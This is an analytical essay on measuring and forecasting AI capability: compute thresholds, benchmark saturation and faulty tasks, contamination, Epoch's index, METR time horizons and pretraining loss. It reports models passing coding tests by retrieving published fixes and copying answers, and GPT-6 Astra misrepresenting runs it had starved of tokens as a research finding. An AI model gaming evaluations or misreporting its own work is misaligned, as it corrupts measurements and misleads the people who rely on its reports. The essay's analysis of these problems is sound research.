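Simply adding inference compute to training compute would hardly ever change whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^19 on a hard task, the total is 1.00001 × 10^24, even though the long run may have made the difference between failure and success. A rule would have to give inference far more weight than training, as Ord's formula does. It would then need an agreed baseline for "usual" inference and an exchange rate between the two that holds across tasks, and the gpt-oss results suggest that no single rate does.

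Adding up all of a model's inference since its release would give inference more weight, but it would measure how much the model has been used rather than how capable it is. A model with 10 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day will use 10^25 FLOP in 500 days without becoming any more capable. Caparelli Piochi warns that an agent's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This can be true of a popular model over its lifetime, but not of a typical task. DeepSeek-R1 would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to match its training compute, and the largest single effort that AISI mentions used 1 billion tokens.

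A limit per task doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but somebody has to decide where a task ends. A user could divide one project into a thousand requests, send them through several accounts, and combine the answers themselves, so the developer would see only ordinary requests.

The developer often would not see how much compute is used to run its model, because one company may train a model, another may run it, and a third may build it into an agent for its own customers. A threshold that combined training and inference compute would make the developer's duties depend on choices that others make after release. Ord describes this as a change from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses, and rules about uses are harder to write and enforce.

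Ord considers a two-part threshold that would avoid measuring use. It would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if their post-training prepared them to benefit from long inference. A developer could tell before release whether its model was covered. But training for long reasoning is now so common that the lower level would apply to most serious models, and the higher one would make little difference.

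Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow per call and test the model for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This is practical for a company that runs its own model, but a limit on each call doesn't restrict how many calls an agent makes. Developers of open-weight models would disclose this information when they publish the weights. They can report the budgets they tested, but they can't limit the budgets of people who run the model on their own chips.

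## Benchmark scores: ceilings, test conditions and contamination

Two models can have the same benchmark score and the same reasoning budget but differ greatly in ability. Both scores may be so close to the maximum that even a much better model could hardly score higher. One model may have had better tools, or have seen some of the questions in training.

### Scores near the ceiling

The logistic curve relates a model's ability to its success rate by this formula:

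success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions gets half of them right. Each further unit of ability raises its score, to 73 percent, then 88, 95, 98 and 99.3.

Chance makes the small gains near the top harder to detect. Every benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and the typical error from sampling n questions is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score. With 200 questions, the error is 3.5 points at a score of 50 percent and 1.5 points at 95 percent. A one-unit gain in ability raises the score by 6.5 times the error in the middle of the scale, but by only twice the error near the top.

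A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. It may still rank small or old models correctly. But a forecaster who follows only the leading models could easily mistake the flattening curve for a slowdown in progress, since a rise from 95 to 98 percent looks much less impressive than one from 73 to 88.

### Faulty questions

Some questions have the wrong answer in the key, and others leave out information that a model needs. If f is the share of faulty questions, then

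reported score = (1 − f) × score on sound questions + f × score on faulty questions

Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's questions are faulty and a strong model gets none of those right. If it answers 98 percent of the sound questions correctly, its reported score will be about 93 percent. A better model can also score lower than a weaker one on questions with wrong answer keys, because the weaker model sometimes picks the keyed answer by mistake.

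Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors. If a model were marked wrong on all of those, its highest possible score would be about 93.5 percent. Leading models had already passed 90 percent when Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced a much harder set of questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

Faults are more common in programming tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as a more reliable subset of an earlier one. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

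The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. The most common fault was a test that required details the bug report didn't mention. For example, one test looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

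That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best model scored 80.9 percent, so it may have solved up to 97 percent of the sound tasks, and most of its apparent room for improvement consisted of faulty tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark, but retracted the advice in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. Human engineers found 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

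Faults can also raise scores, because some tests are lenient enough to pass incomplete fixes. The agents judged leniency to be the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. The remaining faulty tasks, 23 to 25 percent of all tasks, reject correct work or mislead the model. A model that had to rely on the instructions alone should therefore level off at around 75 to 77 percent, unless it guessed some of the hidden requirements, but the best models already scored higher than that.

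### How quickly benchmarks saturate

The first scores in this table are the best that a model achieved when each benchmark came out.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Near the ceiling | Faulty items found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 90% in December 2023 | 6.5% | Saturated |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | About 95% in September 2024 | – | Saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | About 92% in November 2025 | – | Anthropic still used it in February 2026 |
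| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 81% by February 2026 | At least 16% | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23% | 80% eight months later | About 30% | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 |

Google reported the near-ceiling scores for MMLU (Gemini Ultra) and GPQA Diamond (Gemini 3 Pro), and OpenAI reported the one for MATH (o1, on a 500-problem subset). Models took a little over three years to approach the ceiling on MMLU, but eight months on SWE-Bench Pro. A forecasting question that closes in three years may now stay open for two years after its benchmark stops being useful.

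Tests designed to be very hard have not lasted much longer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out the rules of unfamiliar games.

### Harnesses and tools

The ARC-AGI-3 result depended partly on the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits under which a model is tested. OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step of a game to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, considers this reasonable if products such as ChatGPT work the same way. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Some of the apparent jump may come from the adapter,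 and the chart doesn't show how much.

Developers often publish too little about their harnesses for anyone to make this kind of correction. In one week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. By the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubts that ranking because the companies disclosed so little about their prompts, tools and sampling methods.

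A harness can even give a model access to the answers. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from real projects, whose later versions contain the fixes. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, published a study of how models had solved these tasks. In 63 percent of its successful solutions, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max used a fix it had found in the project's history or on the web (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

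Retrieved fixes accounted for 63 percent of the original score, or about 55 of 87 points, but the score fell by only 14 points. The model could therefore apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks with retrieved fixes without looking up the answer. Still, a forecast question about reaching 80 percent would resolve Yes with the first harness and No with the second. The higher score is also well above the estimated ceiling of 75 to 77 percent, while the lower score is below it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

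### New versions under similar names

Benchmark developers often fix faults by publishing a new version, which can change the scores even if the models stay the same. With the best open-source harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original SWE-bench and 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who plotted both scores as one series would wrongly show the model's ability doubling.

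Benchmark names are easy to confuse. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported results under that name, but on 6 February Anthropic changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified". By September OpenAI was reporting results on OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7. A forecasting question about "OSWorld" that doesn't name a version could now refer to the original, OSWorld-Verified or OSWorld 2.0.

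Developers also revise scores after publication. Anthropic first reported 83.97 percent for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, then lowered it to 83.73 after better software for detecting cheating flagged three more answers. Rounded to one decimal place, the score fell from 84.0 to 83.7, a trivial change in measured ability that could still reverse the answer to a question with a threshold of 84.

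### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model trains on the questions or answers of a test. It is hard to prevent for SWE-bench Verified because AI developers train models on public code, and the fixes for the benchmark's tasks are public. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly when the project had added it.

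OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns each to see how much they could recall. All three reproduced fixes or exact details for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from that. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the preceding six months. Even if memory explained only half of the successes on these tasks, it could account for much of the apparent recent progress.

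A model that finds a leaked answer can sometimes solve the question without it. Anthropic found 11 answers on BrowseComp that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. A model's ability therefore lies between its score with every contaminated answer counted and its score with all of them removed.

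### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's questions, by training on many tasks of the same kind. The model gains a real skill, but it may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They write that benchmarks also overstate practical ability because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance.

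These effects are hard to separate. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses realistic tasks from many occupations. Experts wrote the tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but Epoch AI observed early in 2026 that AI's economic effects remained muted. Training aimed at such tasks could explain part of this gap, as could the messiness of real jobs or companies' slow adoption of new tools.

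Outsiders could judge scores better if benchmark maintainers published more. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, this second score would have shown much earlier how few sound tasks remained unsolved.

Epoch AI has started to do some of this checking itself. In October, Stewart (2026) announced its programme of benchmark reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that of the latest benchmarks Epoch had examined, one passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict.

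### Best performance and reliable performance

Even a sound, uncontaminated test usually reports an average over single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed at Google to measure how consistently models succeed at easy tasks. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

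The study gave 18 models repeated attempts at the questions, and reported three results for the best five:

- On a single attempt, they answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly.
- When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100 percent.
- When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

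A model gives 16 answers per family, four for each of four variants. If it were right 97 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right in about 61 percent of families. The measured figure was 86 percent, so the errors must cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

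Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also preferred failures that people would find absurd. The benchmark therefore contains an unusually high share of questions that models find difficult, and the 86 percent figure is probably lower than it would be on a random sample of simple tasks.

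The target determines which of the three results matters. Someone using a model to break into a computer network can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, so a regulator concerned with misuse should look at the best of several attempts. A company that wants to process invoices without human checks needs the model to be right nearly every time. If the model gets each step of a 20-step job right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete the job without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

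### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In the November 2026 round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*, none of the six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie for first place on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

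The percentage is the share of grading criteria that a model's work satisfied, so 65 percent doesn't mean the model could take over 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round. The models may also have satisfied the easier criteria first. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted its report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if everything else in it was right.

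The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and that work is now partly automated. Removing such tasks makes the test harder. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged the same in November. If the tasks changed between the rounds, the newer model may be better despite the equal score.

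## Measures that combine or replace single benchmarks

If leading models can approach the ceiling of a new benchmark in eight months, a forecaster tracking progress for five years has to change tests several times. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so new tests can replace old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would go back to pretraining loss, which needs no test questions.

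### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for general ability, even when two models have no test in common. It uses the logistic curve, which predicts a score from the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty. The same formula also works in reverse and turns a score into a gap:

ability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

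A score of 50 percent means a gap of 0, 73 percent a gap of 1, and 95 percent a gap of about 3. Suppose an old model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model C only on a hard one, and a model B on both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

Model B connects the other two:

1. Set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 0. Model A scored 50 percent on it, so A's ability is also 0.
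2. Model B scored 95 percent on the easy benchmark, so its ability is about 3.
3. Model B scored 27 percent on the hard benchmark, a gap of −1, so the difficulty of that benchmark is 4.
4. Model C scored 73 percent on the hard benchmark, a gap of 1, so its ability is 5.

Model C is five units better than A, although they never took the same test.

Epoch AI applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks and well over a hundred models. Some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so each benchmark also gets a slope:

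score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If models A and C in the example were the fixed points, each unit of ability would equal 4 points, and B would score 142.

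### The trend and the current record

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in about 17 months. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the slower trend ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when developers were already shifting their effort to reasoning models.

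Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The record was 162.5 in June, so a rise of 14 points a year would have brought it to only about 168 by November. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that Epoch AI's estimate of the trend was 16.6 points a year by the end of November. The autumn's models had presumably raised the estimate.

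The index can also show how much the relationship between capability and other proxies, such as training compute, has changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, scores 136.8, higher than the original GPT-4's 126.2.

### Weak links, shifting scores and an arbitrary unit

The scale depends on the models that connect its parts. If model B had scored 97 percent on the easy benchmark instead of 95, its estimated ability would rise by about half a unit, and the estimates for the hard benchmark and model C would rise with it. At 4 index points per unit, C would gain about two index points. The models that link an old test to a new one are often near the ceiling of the old test, where small errors in a score shift the estimates most.

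Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wider for models that have had little testing. The 90 percent interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a span of 17.3 points, which is more than a year of frontier progress. The interval for GPT-5.1 spans only 2.3 points.

A model's score can also change long after its release, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an earlier table, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1 in a later one. The intervals overlap in both tables, so neither order is certain, but the winner of a bet on which model was better would have depended on the day someone checked.

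The choice of benchmarks is a bigger worry over many years. Few tests cover a long enough range of models to measure a trend, and Epoch AI would like more of them outside programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so the index may overstate how fast models have improved at other work. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them but can't remove a bias they share.

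There is no reason to think that a gain from 160 to 170 on the index is as useful as one from 130 to 140. The index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them.

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, called the AECI, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones. o3 scores 149 on the AECI and 147.1 on Epoch AI's version. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate, so using the wrong version could change the answer to a forecast question.

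### METR's time horizon

An hour of human work means something without reference to any other model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR therefore proposed measuring a model by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and researchers record how long they take. The original set combined two existing collections with 66 new, shorter tasks.
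2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

As a formula, with b for how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)))

A model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a b of 0.6 would complete 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80 percent at a task length of about 48 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. The AISI figures for cybersecurity use 80 percent, so they are comparable with METR's 50 percent figures only after conversion.

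The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and a model may need only minutes for work that takes a person four hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, people often misread METR's graph because the measure is complicated. The graph covers mainly software tasks, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share it often imply that models will soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers.

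METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth after this update at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so fast.

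The ECI offers some evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the index's growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October of that year. But both measures rely heavily on programming, so they could share the same bias.

### Tasks too long to time

METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. If the best models' horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would reach about 27 hours by November 2026, longer than nearly every task in the original set.

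Past that point, the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 90 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is about 101 hours if b is 0.6 and about 43 hours if b is 0.9. Only results on much longer tasks could show which value is right.

Timing such tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Three experts working on a 100-hour task would spend 300 hours to produce one human time. METR's November update adds tasks far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the update as evidence that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America notes that the human times for the longer tasks are estimates. The measure therefore loses some of its main advantage, the use of actual human times, for the longest tasks.

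Longer tasks also tend to be more open-ended, which makes success harder to define. A program can test whether code works, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff had to judge the results, and they found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a very long horizon on work that a program can check and a much shorter one on work that requires judgement, and a single figure hides the difference. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

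### Pachocki's proposal

Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require a set of questions that models can exhaust, or data on how long tasks take people. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods rely on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. On this view, the best way to track progress is to measure how well models predict.

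OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, and keeps this code out of their training data. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, meaning that on average it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

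Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each limit would hold until developers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki admits: companies' losses are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, loss misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

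Some of any text is unpredictable, so training can reduce a model's error only to a floor, whose value is unknown. A fall in error from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the reducible error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17 percent if the floor is 0.30.

Loss per token is hard to compare across models partly because they can use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, its total loss is 225. Another model that splits the passage into 200 longer tokens and predicts it equally well has the same total, but a loss of 1.125 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for a new tokeniser introduced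 with GPT-4o.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's loss curve in response. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values. Kaplan also compared loss with Anthropic's internal index. The table gives his figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and adds Epoch AI's public scores. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

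| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss can't measure gains from reinforcement learning. The three Sonnets had nearly the same loss, but the last scored ten points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The public index shows the same pattern, although the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 narrows to about 9 points, so the objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's private scores. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 have identical pretraining loss because they share a pretrained base, but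 R1's public score is 139.7 and V3's is 133.1.

His second objection is that a developer can change the number through how it sets up training or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change its tokeniser, and either could affect the loss. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train any suspect model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

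The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the third objection, that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that scores well, which can include exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

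### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much the first objection matters. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained base on text newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. A linear formula fitted to predict the ECI from this loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variation in scores.

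At a fixed loss, the predicted score still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. If a cap on loss left other progress unchanged, a ten-point gain would take about 17 months instead of nine. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress but is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

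OpenAI's record suggests that a cap on loss might not slow progress. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the public ECI rose by 24.5 points in 19 months, or about 15 points a year, as fast as the whole frontier. A cap at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI in those months. That period includes the switch to reasoning models, which can happen only once, so models may improve more slowly at a fixed loss in future. On the other hand, companies that could improve their models only through later training would probably invest more in it.

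Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. These unused methods would accumulate, and anyone who broke the agreement or stole them could then improve their models very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well.

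They support a limit anyway, because even a temporary delay gives more time, and companies could add rules for later training once a first standard existed. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would solve the problem of comparison. Ivanov found that losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, so the exact choice of text for such a set may not matter much. The correlation also weakens Toby Ord's criticism that OpenAI's curve could partly reflect a greater share of code in recent training data. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Ord's other worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, remains unresolved.

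Loss also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects gains from more efficient pretraining methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural measure for setting limits. Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could use that forecast to decide on safety measures before reinforcement learning begins.

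### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Research speed-up is itself close to a forecasting target, because many forecasters worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

METR investigated AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic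 in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The finding already matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, rather than, say, more compute. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's report, thinks it already has.

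The first condition depends on the unit of the capability scale. Suppose an index rises from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 170 in the next, so that progress seems to be twice as fast in the second year. If the scale were changed so that each point above 150 counted half as much, the rise would be 10 points in both years, and the models would still rank in the same order. "Twice as fast" is therefore meaningful only if equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability, which is an unproven assumption of the logistic formula.

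The second condition requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. One method is to survey staff, but in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also showed that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

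Output is easier to count than opinions, but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon paper, has tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic produces, and some colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments. If each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they write. A larger increase would mean they now write more code for each idea, so discoveries may not increase as much.

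Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. The first has a ceiling, like a benchmark score. Once AI does nearly all the research, the share can't rise much further, even if the research continues to speed up. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

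## Writing forecast questions that keep their meaning

Even with a good measure, the wording of a forecast question can change the answer as much as the technology does. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind in which forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on MATH by 30 June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent.

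### The MATH forecast

MATH contains about 12,000 competition problems for school pupils. Steinhardt (2022) recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* that the record was 6.9 percent when the forecasting contest opened. The final result fell in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distribution.

A Google model called Minerva set the new record. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues made it by training an older model, PaLM, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). PaLM scored 8.8 percent on MATH. Minerva scored 33.6 percent when it gave one answer to each problem, and 50.3 percent when it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and software kept the most common answer.

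The forecast was 37.6 points below the figure that counted and 20.9 points below the single-attempt figure, so voting explains a little under half of the miss. The rest was error about how fast models would improve. Other forecasters underestimated that pace too. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3 percent was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

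The choice of date mattered even more than voting. Google released Minerva's result on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the record would still have been about 7 percent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Benchmark records rise in jumps, so the record on any single date depends partly on when companies publish.

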